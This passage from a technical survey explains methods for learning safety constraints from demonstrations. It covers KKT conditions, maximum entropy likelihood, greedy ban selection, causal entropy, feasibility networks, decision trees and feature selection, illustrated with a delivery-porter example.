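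A robot that cannot jump must cross this outer shell to reach the interior, so an unbroken shell would be enough to keep it out. In practice the shell has gaps. A demonstrator who minimises distance and walks in a straight line reveals nothing about either side of the line, because no shorter path exists. For the same reason, Chou and colleagues could not guarantee that the parts of an obstacle near its long straight edges were unsafe.

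The guarantee also requires the grid to line up with the edges of the unsafe region, and the recorded points to be close enough together that a trajectory cannot pass through a cell without a point being recorded there. If the points are too sparse, the result holds only for the unsafe region plus a margin, which can be as wide as the distance the vehicle could travel during the longest sampled segment. In an experiment with a simulated car, the program marked some safe ground as unsafe for this reason.

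The larger weakness is the assumption of an optimal demonstrator. If the porter's route may cost up to a fraction δ more than the best permitted one, only trajectories cheaper than

cost of the demonstration / (1 + δ)

are certain to break a rule. For the corridor trip with δ = 0.5, this limit is 3 / 1.5 = 2. The laboratory route costs exactly 2, so a porter who sometimes takes routes half as long again as necessary has proved nothing. Chou and colleagues offer a softer version, which assigns each cheaper trajectory a probability of being unsafe. They used it on recordings of people steering a simulated car. Trajectories more than 10 per cent cheaper than the person's own counted as certainly unsafe, and the probability fell steadily to zero as the costs became equal. The learned map had larger errors than in any of their other experiments.

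One demonstration was enough when the constraint concerned a single measured property. A planning program drove a simulated robot over hilly ground where slopes of 0.05 or more were forbidden. Chou and colleagues divided the slope scale into steps of 0.005 and recovered the limit exactly from that one trip. The constraint was known in advance to depend on slope, so the learner only had to place one boundary on the scale, and a route over hills crosses many slopes.

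### Reading a limit from behaviour that presses against it

Chou and colleagues needed an exact model of how the vehicle moves. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn that model from the demonstration. They then look for places where a limit seems to restrict the demonstrator. Suppose a driver in a hurry stays at exactly 100 km/h, although the road is clear and the car could go faster. Driving slightly faster would improve the score, so a constraint probably limits the speed to 100 km/h.

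The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions state this precisely. At a constrained optimum, a small change in the trajectory can improve the reward only if it violates the task's dynamics or a constraint. Each constraint c ≤ 0 has a multiplier λ ≥ 0, which measures how hard the demonstrator presses against it, and

λ × c = 0

at every step. A constraint that the demonstrator is not touching therefore has no influence on the trajectory nearby. If the user knows the form of the constraint but not its value, such as "stay to the right of some position", a program can search for the value that best satisfies these conditions. Zhang and colleagues tried this on four simulated systems, using one demonstration of each both to learn the motion model and to find the limit.

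| Simulated system | True limit | Recovered limit |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.04 | 0.048 |
| Quadcopter | 64 | 64 |
| HalfCheetah | −3.0 | −2.98 |
| BlockedAnt | −3.0 | −2.05 |

The poor result for BlockedAnt came with a demonstration that fitted the KKT conditions less well. The ant has to stay to the right of the limit, so the estimate of −2.05 forbids some safe ground. ICSDICE, a rival method that also used recordings of imperfect behaviour, put the limit at −3.99, an error of about the same size that would let the ant into forbidden ground.

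For constraints of unknown form, Zhang and colleagues also look for better routes than the demonstrated ones. Their program makes small random changes to the demonstrated actions and predicts the outcome with the learned motion model. It keeps each altered trajectory that scores higher than the demonstration, counting an estimate of the reward still to come after the trajectory ends. Without this estimate, the program might keep a burst of speed that leaves the robot in a bad position. It uses the kept trajectories as artificial examples of forbidden behaviour, so nobody has to record a real violation.

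Zhang and colleagues prove that an altered trajectory with a higher score must break a constraint, provided that the motion model and the estimate of future reward are exact and the demonstrator is globally optimal. If it broke none, the demonstrator could have followed it, and the demonstration would not have been the best permitted trajectory. The KKT conditions require only local optimality, meaning that no small permitted change would improve the trajectory. A porter who walks the corridor efficiently but has never heard of the laboratory is locally but not globally optimal, so treating the better route as proof of a constraint would produce a false ban. Zhang and colleagues do not expect their assumptions to hold exactly, so they use the higher score as a rough filter.

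### Better routes as evidence of a constraint

Scobee and Sastry treated a better route that the demonstrator didn't take as probabilistic evidence of a constraint rather than proof. The evidence is weak if the route is slightly better and strong if it is much better. They noted that the 2018 method lets a user rank the possible constraints but offers no principle for doing so. The maximum entropy model provides one.

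They start by treating all constraint sets as equally plausible before seeing any data. The most probable set is then the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. If C is a set of bans and the reward already includes β, the probability of one demonstration is

P(demonstration | C) = exp(reward of the demonstration) / Z(C)

as long as C allows the demonstration, and 0 otherwise. This is the maximum entropy formula, except that Z(C) covers only the trajectories that C still allows. The probability of several independent demonstrations is the product of such terms.

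A ban cannot change the reward of a trip that the porter has already made, so it can raise the probability only by making Z(C) smaller. Let p be the probability that a demonstrator with no constraints would have taken a trajectory that C forbids. Removing those trajectories multiplies Z by 1 − p. With N demonstrations, the ban therefore multiplies their likelihood by

(1 / (1 − p))ᴺ

So the best set of bans removes the most probable trajectories without removing any demonstration.

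The three routes through the building show how this works. Every route earns the same 12 points for delivery, so we can leave those out and score the laboratory at −2, the corridor at −3 and the yard at −4. The porter takes the corridor. With β = 1,

Z = exp(−2) + exp(−3) + exp(−4) = 0.135 + 0.050 + 0.018 = 0.203

and the probability of the corridor is 0.050 / 0.203 = 0.245. A ban on the laboratory removes the largest term, which leaves Z = 0.068 and raises the probability to 0.731. The likelihood ratio is 2.99 for one demonstration and 8.9 for two.

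| Bans | Probability of the corridor, β = 1 | Probability of the corridor, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.245 | 0.047 |
| Yard | 0.269 | 0.047 |
| Laboratory | 0.731 | 0.953 |
| Laboratory and yard | 1 | 1 |

A ratio of 3 is modest evidence. Someone who gave a laboratory ban a 10 per cent chance before the trip should give it about 25 per cent afterwards, and about 50 per cent after a second identical trip. With β = 3, one demonstration gives a ratio of about 20, which would move the same person from 10 per cent to 69 per cent. As β grows, the ratio increases without limit, and the method approaches Chou and colleagues' rule that a better route the demonstrator didn't take is proof of a constraint.

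### Why likelihood alone bans too much

The last row of the table is a problem because banning the yard as well as the laboratory gives the corridor a probability of 1, which no explanation can exceed. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the learner may forbid any combination of states and actions, the best answer is always to forbid everything the demonstrator did not do. This happens even when the demonstrator has no preferences. At β = 0 the porter picks one of the three routes at random, and banning the other two still triples the likelihood.

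The porter probably avoided the yard because the route is long. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues explain in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a place with little reward can be missing from the demonstrations without being forbidden. The likelihood partly reflects this, since banning the yard after the laboratory multiplies the likelihood by only 1.37. But that is still more than 1, so something other than likelihood has to stop the learner from banning the yard.

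One remedy is to restrict the learner to a list of plausible constraints. An engineer who knows that rules in this building apply to rooms with equipment could leave the yard off the list. This works well with one demonstration because it requires no further data, but the learner cannot find a rule the engineer left out.

Another remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty for each ban. Banning the laboratory raises the log-probability of one corridor trip by 1.09, and banning the yard as well raises it by a further 0.31. With a penalty of 0.5 per ban, the learner would keep the first ban and reject the second. After two identical trips, however, the gain from banning the yard doubles to 0.63, and the learner bans it too. A long run of identical trips would be a reason to suspect the yard, since ten corridor trips in a row would have a probability of about 4 per cent if only the laboratory were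 off limits. But two in a row would have a probability of 53 per cent, so the penalty has to be high enough that two trips don't lead the learner to ban the yard. Scobee and Sastry also point out that comparing every combination of bans quickly becomes impractical, since 50 possible bans have more than a thousand trillion combinations.

### Adding one ban at a time

Their own solution is to consider only small constraints, each forbidding one state, action or feature, and to add them one at a time until the next would make little difference.

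1. Start with the nominal model and no bans.
2. Compute how a demonstrator following the maximum entropy model would behave under the current bans.
3. For each candidate ban, compute the share of trajectories that would break it at least once.
4. Discard any candidate that a demonstration breaks.
5. Provisionally add the remaining candidate with the largest share.
6. If the improvement in fit is below a threshold, drop this last ban and stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

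In step 3, the usual maximum entropy calculation would count a trajectory twice if it crossed the same room twice, because it gives the average number of visits to each state. Scobee and Sastry changed the calculation to record only whether a trajectory has visited the room. In a deterministic task, a ban can also leave another state with no permitted action. The program then forbids moves into that state too, and repeats the check until it finds no more dead ends.

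Choosing the best candidate at each step does not always give the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that it cannot fall too far behind. After i bans, the share of probability removed is at least

1 − ((i − 1) / i)ⁱ

times the share that the best possible set of i bans would remove. This factor is 1 for one ban, 0.75 for two and 0.70 for three, and it falls towards 0.63. The proof uses the same theory of covering problems that lies behind Brown and Niekum's method for choosing demonstrations.

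The bound applies to the probability removed, so it can be a weak guarantee about the likelihood, which depends on the probability left. Suppose the best two bans would remove 99 per cent of the probability, which would multiply the likelihood of one demonstration by 100. The bound guarantees only that the algorithm removes about 74 per cent, which in this worst case would multiply the likelihood by 3.9. The bound also does not show that the bans are real, since two false bans that remove the same amount of probability would satisfy it equally well.

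The stopping rule uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted mix of trajectories is from the mix in the demonstrations. It is 0 when the two match. If every demonstration is the same trip, it equals minus the natural logarithm of that trip's probability under the model. Scobee and Sastry preferred it to the likelihood because it does not depend on the number of demonstrations, so the same threshold can be used for datasets of different sizes. They chose 0.1.

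For the corridor trip with β = 1, the divergence is 1.41 with no bans, 0.31 with the laboratory banned and 0 with the yard banned too. Banning the yard improves the fit by 0.31, which is above the threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm wrongly bans it. With β = 3, the divergence after the laboratory ban is only 0.05. Banning the yard can then improve the fit by at most 0.05, so the algorithm correctly stops there. The threshold therefore cannot be chosen separately from β. In this building, any threshold between 0.32 and 1.09 would have given the right answer at β = 1.

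The divergence is the same for one trip down the corridor as for a hundred. This makes the rule convenient for large datasets but risky for small ones, because a single trip counts as a complete description of the porter's habits. If only the laboratory is off limits, a learner that sees one trip, with β = 1 and a threshold of 0.1, will always ban both the laboratory and the permitted route the porter didn't take, so half of its bans will be false. The threshold should therefore be higher for one or two demonstrations than for a hundred.

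### Tests on a grid and on people

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid. The demonstrator travelled from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, could move in eight directions and tried to keep the distance short. The real task forbade certain states, actions and features. Given 100 simulated demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm found a feature constraint, then an action constraint, then state constraints, all of them real. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The demonstrator would rarely make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations was unsurprising.

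Scobee and Sastry then varied the number of demonstrations and the threshold, averaging results over ten random sets of demonstrations for each setting. The proportion of false constraints fell with more demonstrations and rose with lower thresholds. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the learned model matched the demonstrations closely, but many of its constraints were false. A good fit to a handful of demonstrations is therefore poor evidence that the constraints are right, because the algorithm can always improve the fit by adding constraints. They recommend a threshold of 0.1 if there are enough demonstrations.

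The test with people used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm divided the floor into one-foot squares, and the only constraints it considered were bans on entering a square. It found the obstacle in the middle of the room but did not mark every square the obstacle covered, although the squares it did mark made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three squares of empty floor. Lowering the threshold to fill in the rest of the obstacle could have added more such errors. A robot using this map would probably move around the room safely, but an engineer could not treat the map as an accurate record of what is on the floor.

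Both this algorithm and the integer program also need demonstrations without any violations. If the porter once ran through the laboratory to answer a fire alarm and that trip is in the data, neither method can ban the laboratory. With two demonstrations, someone can check each by hand for violations. The greedy algorithm also needs a list of candidate constraints to choose from. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the same likelihood but represents the constraint with a neural network instead of a list.

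### When moves have random outcomes

Suppose the porter can take the corridor and lose 3 points, or take a goods lift and lose 1 point if it works and 9 if it sticks. The lift sticks half the time, so a porter who takes it loses 5 points on average. A sensible porter therefore usually takes the corridor.

Ziebart and colleagues' approximation for random outcomes gives a different answer. With β = 1, the lift has a weight of 0.5 × exp(−1) + 0.5 × exp(−9) = 0.184, against exp(−3) = 0.050 for the corridor. The model predicts that the porter will take the lift in 79 per cent of runs, because it treats the porter as partly able to choose whether the lift sticks. Assuming a ban on the lift therefore multiplies the likelihood of one corridor trip by 4.7, and of two trips by 22. The learner would infer a rule against the lift when the porter was only avoiding the risk of it sticking.

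Baert and colleagues describe a related bias that comes from how entropy is defined. The entropy of a whole trajectory adds the randomness of the environment to the randomness of the demonstrator's choices, so a model that maximises it favours actions with uncertain results, some of which may be dangerous. Causal entropy counts only the randomness of the choices, given what the demonstrator knew when making them.

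McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, rebuilt the method on causal entropy. Working backwards from the end of the task, they compute two quantities for each state s and action a:

Q(s, a) = reward of a in s + average of V over the possible next states

V(s) = log of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over the permitted actions

The probability of an action is exp(Q − V). Because Q averages over chance outcomes before the exponential is taken, the lift now has a weight of exp(−5) = 0.007, and we would expect the porter to take it in 12 per cent of runs. We would therefore usually expect a trip down the corridor, and a ban on the lift makes that trip only 1.13 times as likely.

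A new ban lowers V at the start of the task and raises the likelihood of a demonstration by a factor of exp(V before − V after). In a deterministic task, this factor is the old Z divided by the new one. McPherson and colleagues compute the factor for every candidate ban during the same backward pass that computes V, so the correction takes no more computing time, in order of magnitude, than the original method.

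Random outcomes also make a strict ban on a state hard to apply. Suppose a robot passing the laboratory has a 2 per cent chance of drifting through its open door. A rule that forbids any risk of entering would forbid the corridor as well, and the porter's trip would contradict it. McPherson and colleagues use a chance constraint instead, which limits the probability of entering a forbidden state x at each move:

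P(next state is x) ≤ ψ(x)

Setting ψ to 0 gives a strict ban, and setting it to 1 removes the constraint. With ψ = 0.02, the robot is allowed to pass the door but not to steer through it.

The choice of ψ also tends to ban too much. Lowering ψ never reduces the likelihood, so McPherson and colleagues choose the lowest value that permits every demonstrated move, and raise it only if some state would otherwise have no permitted action. The learned tolerance is therefore usually the largest risk the demonstrator took. A porter who would accept a 20 per cent risk, but faced only a 2 per cent risk during the recording, appears to tolerate 2 per cent. Underestimating the tolerance is safer than overestimating it, but one demonstration gives only a lower limit on what the porter would accept.

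McPherson and colleagues tested the method on a grid where one move in ten slipped in a random wrong direction, using 100 simulated demonstrations. They fixed ψ at 0.25 for every real and candidate constraint on a state, so the test does not show how well the method learns a risk tolerance. The first few constraints the method added raised the likelihood sharply, and the gains dropped off after the fourth. Stopping there would have missed a real constraint, because the fifth was correct. The sixth was false and lay just outside the area the demonstrator had covered. The method also missed the real constraints that lay further from the demonstrated routes.

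How much the correction matters depends on how random the task is. Baert and colleagues compared several methods on a grid in which, with a set probability, the agent moved to a random neighbouring cell instead of the one it chose. They gave each method 50 demonstrations. A version of Chou and colleagues' sampling method recovered the constraints every time when nothing was random, but became unreliable as randomness increased. Including somewhat worse trajectories among the samples reduced the number of violations but required more computation. The methods based on ordinary entropy worked at low levels of randomness but failed at higher ones. Baert and colleagues' method uses causal entropy and learns by trial and error in a simulator, and its performance declined only slightly as randomness increased.

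## Learning from raw observations instead of hand-crafted features

Most of the methods so far need someone to specify in advance what a reward or constraint can depend on, such as a list of rooms, a grid of floor squares or the slope of the ground. These features determine which differences between situations the learner considers. Chou and colleagues could recover a slope limit from a single trip because they had specified that only slope mattered. When nobody can specify the features, the learner has to work with raw sensor data and can infer much less from a single trip.

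### When a feature is missing

Liu and colleagues describe a motorway merge where the safe gap depends partly on the weather. Suppose a driver leaves at least 20 metres on a dry road and at least 40 metres in rain. An engineer records one merge in each condition, with gaps of exactly 20 and 40 metres. The engineer then gives the learner a feature list that includes gap and speed but not rain.

A hard constraint has to permit everything the driver did, so the strictest minimum gap that fits both recordings is 20 metres, which is dangerous in rain. A learner that infers a reward by matching the average gap would aim for about 30 metres in all weather, which is too close in rain and needlessly far on a dry road. Recording more merges would not fix either mistake, because the right gap depends on the weather, which the learner has no data about.

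One remedy is to give the learner everything the car records and let it work out what matters. But suppose the car also logs 20 yes-or-no facts unrelated to the weather, such as whether the radio is on, and each is equally likely to be yes or no. On average, ten will differ between the two merges, and each of those ten explains the change in gap as well as rain does. With five merges in mixed weather, about one false explanation remains, and with ten merges almost none do. A camera image with 10,000 black-or-white pixels would leave about 5,000 false explanations after two merges. Bringing the expected number below one would take 15 merges, even if the learner considered only rules that depend on a single pixel. A neural network can also combine pixels, so many more rules would fit.

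Qu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, turned this trade-off into a procedure for choosing a reward model. The user supplies several families of rewards, for example with different feature lists. The program scores each family by how badly its best-fitting reward fits the demonstrations, plus a penalty for the family's flexibility, and picks the family with the lowest total. No small change to an optimal policy can raise its reward, so a candidate reward fits badly if a small change to the demonstrator's policy would raise that reward a lot.

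For a weighted sum of features, the penalty grows with the number and size of the features and shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations. Doubling the number of similar features therefore requires four times as many demonstrations to keep the penalty the same. The general theorem behind the method also adds an error term that depends only on the number of samples and the confidence required. At 95 per cent confidence with one sample, this term is about four times the largest possible loss, and it takes 17 samples to bring it below that loss. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for one or two demonstrations. The procedure also cannot identify rain as relevant if none of the families includes it.

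A learner without hand-crafted features needs another source of information, which can be more demonstrations, stronger assumptions about how the demonstrator behaves, or knowledge from outside the task, such as related tasks or pretrained models.

### Rewards without a feature list

Researchers first replaced the feature list with a neural network in reward learning. In 2015 Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner published a deep version of maximum entropy IRL, in which a network takes a description of the state and outputs its reward. Ziebart and colleagues had adjusted each weight by the difference between a feature's demonstrated total and its expected total. For a network parameter θ, the slope is

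sum over states of (demonstrated visits − expected visits) × (change in the state's reward per unit of θ)

To compute the expected visits, the program needed a model of the task and had to solve the planning problem again after each update.

Guided cost learning (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) removed the need for a model. It trains a policy alongside the reward and uses that policy's trajectories to estimate Z, the sum over all trajectories in the maximum entropy formula. The policy produces some trajectories too often and others too rarely, so the method reweights them to correct the estimate.

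Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in the same year, trains two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to distinguish the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's, and the learner earns reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the demonstrator's. If the learner imitates perfectly, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere, so an engineer could not use it as a reward in another building.

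Fu, Luo and Levine addressed this in 2017 with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). They built the discriminator around a score with two parts:

score = g(state) + γ × h(next state) − h(state)

The terms with h have the same form as potential-based shaping, so they can account for the part of the score that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. g then recovers the true reward up to a constant, under conditions that include deterministic moves and a reward that depends only on the state. The reception example breaks the condition on the reward, because the porter earns different rewards for the two moves available at the dock.

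These methods made it possible to learn rewards from high-dimensional observations, but they don't reduce the number of rewards that fit one demonstration. They also usually need a lot of trial and error, as Chiang and colleagues' single-demonstration agents did.

### A network that learns which moves are allowed

Malik, Anwar and colleagues made the same change for constraints in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their network, a feasibility function ζ(s, a), outputs the probability that action a is allowed in state s. A trajectory's feasibility is the product of these probabilities over its steps. Three steps at 0.9 each give 0.73, but 200 steps at 0.99 each give only 0.13, so a long trajectory can have low feasibility even when each step is very likely allowed.

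The probability of a trajectory is then

P(trajectory) = exp(β × reward of the trajectory) × ζ(trajectory) / Z

where Z adds up the top line over all trajectories. If every ζ is exactly 0 or 1, this is the earlier formula for hard bans. A network with continuous outputs can instead improve gradually, by following the slope of the log-likelihood:

average slope of log ζ over the demonstrations − average slope of log ζ over the learner's own trajectories

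The learner's trajectories come from a policy that maximizes reward under the current feasibility function. If each place had a separate value of log ζ, the slope for that value would be the demonstrator's average number of visits to that place minus the policy's.

The three delivery routes illustrate this effect after one corridor trip with β = 1. The first column of slopes applies when all three routes start with equal feasibility, and the second applies when the laboratory route's feasibility has fallen to 0.1 while the other two are at 1.

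| Route | Porter's share of trips | Slope at the start | Slope once the laboratory is at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0 | −0.67 | −0.17 |
| Corridor | 1 | +0.76 | +0.39 |
| Yard | 0 | −0.09 | −0.22 |

At first the laboratory's feasibility falls much faster than the yard's, because a learner with no constraint would use the laboratory most. Once the laboratory is nearly closed, the learner uses the yard more often, and the yard's feasibility starts to fall faster than the laboratory's. With enough training, the network would ban both, the same mistake that results from using likelihood alone to choose a list of bans.

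To discourage unnecessary bans, Malik and colleagues subtract a sparsity term, δ times the sum of 1 − ζ(trajectory) over the demonstrations and the learner's trajectories, with δ set to 0.5 or 0.6. This term favors higher feasibility scores, but it can't separate the yard from the laboratory in the delivery task. The term pushes a route's feasibility up and the likelihood pushes it down, both in proportion to how often the learner takes that route. When the two places have equal feasibility, the term therefore slows or reverses both bans equally. The yard stays permitted mainly if training stops soon enough. In a real network, places share parameters, so the effect is harder to predict.

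The full procedure alternates between the policy and the network.

1. Train a policy to maximise reward while keeping its expected infeasibility below a small limit. The limit cannot be 0, because the network never outputs exactly 1.
2. Record trajectories from this policy.
3. Use them and the demonstrations to update the feasibility network, up to ten times.
4. Return to step 1.

Training a policy is slow, so step 3 uses the same policy for several updates. Its trajectories become outdated as the network changes, so Malik and colleagues weight each step by its new feasibility divided by its old one. They also stop updating early if the old policy differs too much from the one the new network implies. Both corrections were important in tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner.

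The number of demonstrations they used rose with the number of measurements describing the state.

| Task | State measurements | Demonstrations | Steps in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track on a grid | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| HalfCheetah | 18 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 113 | 45 | 500 |

On the track, the agent is supposed to drive clockwise and earns 3 points whenever it moves onto a tile marked with a dollar sign. Without a constraint, it repeatedly steps on and off one such tile and earns more than the demonstrator. One demonstration was enough to stop this, but the network's only inputs were the tile number and a choice between two directions. In the robot tasks, the agent was rewarded for distance in any direction, and a hidden constraint barred positions below −3. Malik and colleagues' method matched the expert in all three tasks, as did a version of GAIL they had adapted to use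 the known reward. A plain classifier trained to separate the demonstrations from the unconstrained agent's behaviour did much worse.

Malik and colleagues transferred the constraints learned on the Ant to an Ant with two of its four legs disabled and to a simple point robot rewarded for circling at a distance of 10 units. Averaged over five runs, both robots reached expert-level performance with the constraint from Malik and colleagues' own method. With the constraints from GAIL and the plain classifier, the robots broke no rules but earned less reward than agents that ignored the constraint, probably because these constraints banned too much.

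Unlike the Ant, a point robot has no legs, so the network could use only measurements that both robots share. Malik and colleagues retrained it using only the Ant's two position coordinates. They had replaced the formula for the constraint with a network, but a person still chose two of the 113 features for the transfer test.

### Places that both the porter and the learner visit

The plain classifier does badly partly because it labels every state in the demonstrations as allowed and every state in the learner's trajectories as forbidden. The porter and the learner both start at the dock and finish at the office, so those places get both labels. With equal numbers of trips from each, the classifier's best output for a place is the porter's share of all visits to it. With β = 1 and no constraint yet, the learner takes the corridor in 24 per cent of trips. The classifier then gives the dock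 and the office 0.5 each, and the corridor and the lobby 0.8 each. Multiplying the four values gives the porter's own trip a feasibility of only 0.16.

Malik and colleagues' gradient handles this better. At the dock, one visit by the porter cancels one visit by the learner, and the sparsity term can then raise the dock's feasibility. But if the learner stays there for an extra step, its two visits outnumber the porter's one, and the gradient for the dock turns negative even though the porter has shown that the dock is allowed.

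Positive-unlabelled learning avoids the conflict by changing what the labels mean. The demonstrated states are positive examples, which are known to be allowed. The learner's states have no label, because they are a mixture of allowed and forbidden ones. If a share q of the learner's states is allowed, and the demonstrations are a representative sample of those allowed states, then

P(state is allowed) = q × (frequency in the demonstrations) / (frequency in the learner's data)

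Suppose the learner always takes the laboratory route, so its visits are split equally among the dock, the laboratory and the office. Two thirds of these visits are to allowed places. If the demonstrations were split equally between the dock and the office, the formula would give (2/3 × 1/2) / (1/3) = 1 for the dock, which is correct. But the porter also spent time in the corridor and the lobby, so only a quarter of the demonstrated visits are to the dock. The formula then gives 0.5, because the learner's one route doesn't cover a representative sample of the places the porter may go.

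A two-step version relies less on this assumption. The program first selects unlabelled states that are far enough from every demonstration to count as reliably forbidden, then trains a classifier on only those states and the demonstrations. Peng and Billard applied this approach to constraints in 2024. The dock now has only one label, because a state that appears in a demonstration can never become a forbidden example. The user has to choose how to measure distance, and so decide which differences between states matter. The yard is allowed but far from the porter's path, so the program can still label it forbidden, and avoiding this mistake requires evidence about reward.

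### Readable rules from a decision tree

A decision tree is less flexible than a neural network, but a person can read the rules it produces. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, built trees from demonstrations, with no examples of forbidden behaviour. The designer supplies a list of features. For each feature, the program estimates where the demonstrated values cluster and divides the range into intervals around the clusters. It splits the data on the feature that gives the cleanest division, then repeats the process inside each interval. The resulting boxes contain the demonstrated behaviour, and everything outside them is forbidden.

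In a small example, an agent has to travel from the bottom left of a square to the top right, and three demonstrations go along the bottom and then up the right-hand side. The tree describes them with two boxes, which the program turns into a formula with six conditions. After simplification, one rule remains:

forbidden if x is between 0.1 and 0.7 and y is above 0.3

To simplify the formula, the program trains an agent under all the rules, records how often the agent breaks each one, and deletes those it almost never breaks. Baert and colleagues reason that an agent seeking reward will keep breaking a real constraint but has little reason to go where there is no reward. In the delivery task, this step could remove a false ban on the yard, which the tree would otherwise include because the porter never went there. But in their published examples, they deleted a rule only if the agent broke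 it in fewer than one check in a thousand, so the ban would remain if the agent occasionally tried the yard.

The tree also forbids any value outside the range in the demonstrations. If a porter walks at 1.0 to 1.2 metres per second on a single trip, the tree treats 1.3 as a violation. Baert and colleagues found that deeper trees, which follow the demonstrations more closely, tend to reduce violations but can also limit exploration and lower the reward. They picked the best depth for each task.

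A union of boxes is not convex in general, although they argue that these boxes together form a convex set. In the small example, the points (0.1, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.9) are both inside the boxes, but the point halfway between them is in the forbidden area. The tree can still be useful, but without convexity, the earlier safety guarantee they connect it to does not apply.

Baert and colleagues tested the method on a simple point robot and a simulated car. Each had to reach a goal or push a box while avoiding hazards. The researchers also tried each learned constraint on the other robot and the other task. Cost in the table measures real violations, so lower is better.

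| Constraint learned from | Used for | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reaching | Point robot, reaching | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Car, reaching | Point robot, reaching | 12.2 | 41.0 |
| Point robot, pushing | Point robot, reaching | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Point robot, pushing | Point robot, pushing | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Point robot, reaching | Point robot, pushing | 0.6 | 54.5 |

The constraint transferred fairly well from the car to the point robot, although violations rose by almost half. It transferred less well in the other direction, where the car's reward fell from 15.1 to 4.9. Transfer between tasks was worse. Rules from the pushing task almost stopped the point robot from reaching its goal, and rules from the reaching task doubled the violations during pushing. The tree had learned what is normal for one task as well as what is dangerous. The feature list also helped the tree a great deal,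 since 16 of the 20 measurements came from a sensor that someone had already set up to recognize hazards and report how close the nearest one is in each direction.

From recordings of German motorway traffic, the tree learned minimum and maximum speeds, minimum distances from the road edges, and a minimum gap of 18.83 to the cars ahead and behind. Agents that followed these rules collided and left the road less often than agents with a hand-designed penalty for doing so. One rule required the car to move left whenever the next lane was clear for a long way in both directions. Baert and colleagues call this rule debatable. An engineer can find this kind of error in a formula but would struggle to find it in a network. The feature list did not include weather, so the minimum gap is the same in rain as on a dry road.

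### Choosing features with a statistical test

A designer who does not know which measurements matter may still collect many of them and let a program choose. In *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations*, Gaurav (2025) first tested a constraint learner without that selection step. The learner received all the measurements and actions of two simulated robots, although the true constraint required only that one coordinate stay at or above −1. The learned constraint showed no clear step at −1. The robots' behaviour also matched the expert's less closely than when the learner saw only that coordinate, with a mismatch of 5.20 against 3.43 for HalfCheetah and 2.95 against 2.49 for the Ant. These differences are smaller than their combined standard errors, so the missing step is the better evidence. Gaurav attributes the problem to overfitting, because there was too little data for so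 many inputs.

His remedy compares the demonstrations with trajectories from an agent that has the reward but no constraint. For each measurement, the program computes the fraction of recorded values below each possible level, once for the demonstrator and once for the agent. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest difference between the two fractions at any level. A large difference suggests that the demonstrator was avoiding something the measurement can detect.

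The simple version ranks the measurements once. A slower version chooses the measurement with the largest difference, learns a constraint from it, trains a new agent under that constraint, and runs the test again. It stops when no remaining difference is statistically significant. Repeating the test helps when measurements carry the same information. When Gaurav added an exact copy of the relevant position to a pole-balancing task, the simple version typically ranked the copy second, just after the original. The slower version typically ranked it fourth, because a constraint on the original had already removed most of the difference.

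The slower version ranked the correct coordinate first among 24 inputs in three of five HalfCheetah runs. For the Ant, which has 121 inputs, it ranked the correct coordinate between fifth and seventh. When Gaurav had the program stop automatically, it kept four of the Ant's inputs, including the correct one. On a driving task, it kept seven of 16 inputs, including all five that he considered relevant. It was less useful on a simplified version of that task, where it kept all five inputs although two were irrelevant.

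The test needs more demonstrations than it seems to. Gaurav treats every time step as a separate sample, so one demonstration provides hundreds. Because neighbouring steps are correlated, as in Abbeel and Ng's drives, it would be safer to count each demonstration as one sample. With two demonstrations counted this way and unlimited agent runs, the usual formula for his 1 per cent significance level requires the two fractions being compared to differ by at least 1.15. They can't differ by more than 1, so the test could not select anything.

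It would also miss the merging rule. Driving doesn't affect the weather, so if the demonstrator and the unconstrained agent drive in the same conditions, they spend the same fraction of time in rain. The statistic for rain is then zero, and the program discards it. Rain affects the rule only in combination with the gap, but the program tests each measurement separately.

All three approaches reduce the work of writing a constraint by hand, but a designer still has to supply several things.

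| Approach | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|
| Feasibility network | Reward, simulator and sparsity weight, plus a choice of shared measurements if the constraint has to transfer |
| One-class decision tree | Feature list and tree depth, plus a reward and a simulator for deleting rules |
| Automatic feature selection | A set of measurements that includes the relevant ones, a reward, a simulator and a significance level |

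### Learning a constraint without unsafe data

Malik and colleagues' learner finds out which places are forbidden by entering them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not around real people or machines. ICSDICE, which Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, learns from existing recordings, some of which may show violations. Zhang and colleagues' October 2026 method learns the constraint only from demonstrations that obey it. When the form of the constraint is unknown, Zhang and colleagues represent it with a network that outputs a number for each state and action, and a number above 0 means that taking that action in that state is forbidden. They train the network on two kinds of evidence.

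The first comes from the demonstrated steps. The network should output 0 or less there, and according to the KKT conditions, its output should help explain why the demonstrator didn't collect more reward. Another term keeps the outputs close to 0 so that the boundary stays near the demonstrated behaviour. The full KKT conditions link each step to the next, but training with them was numerically unstable and crashed on some tasks, so Zhang and colleagues use an approximation that treats each step separately.

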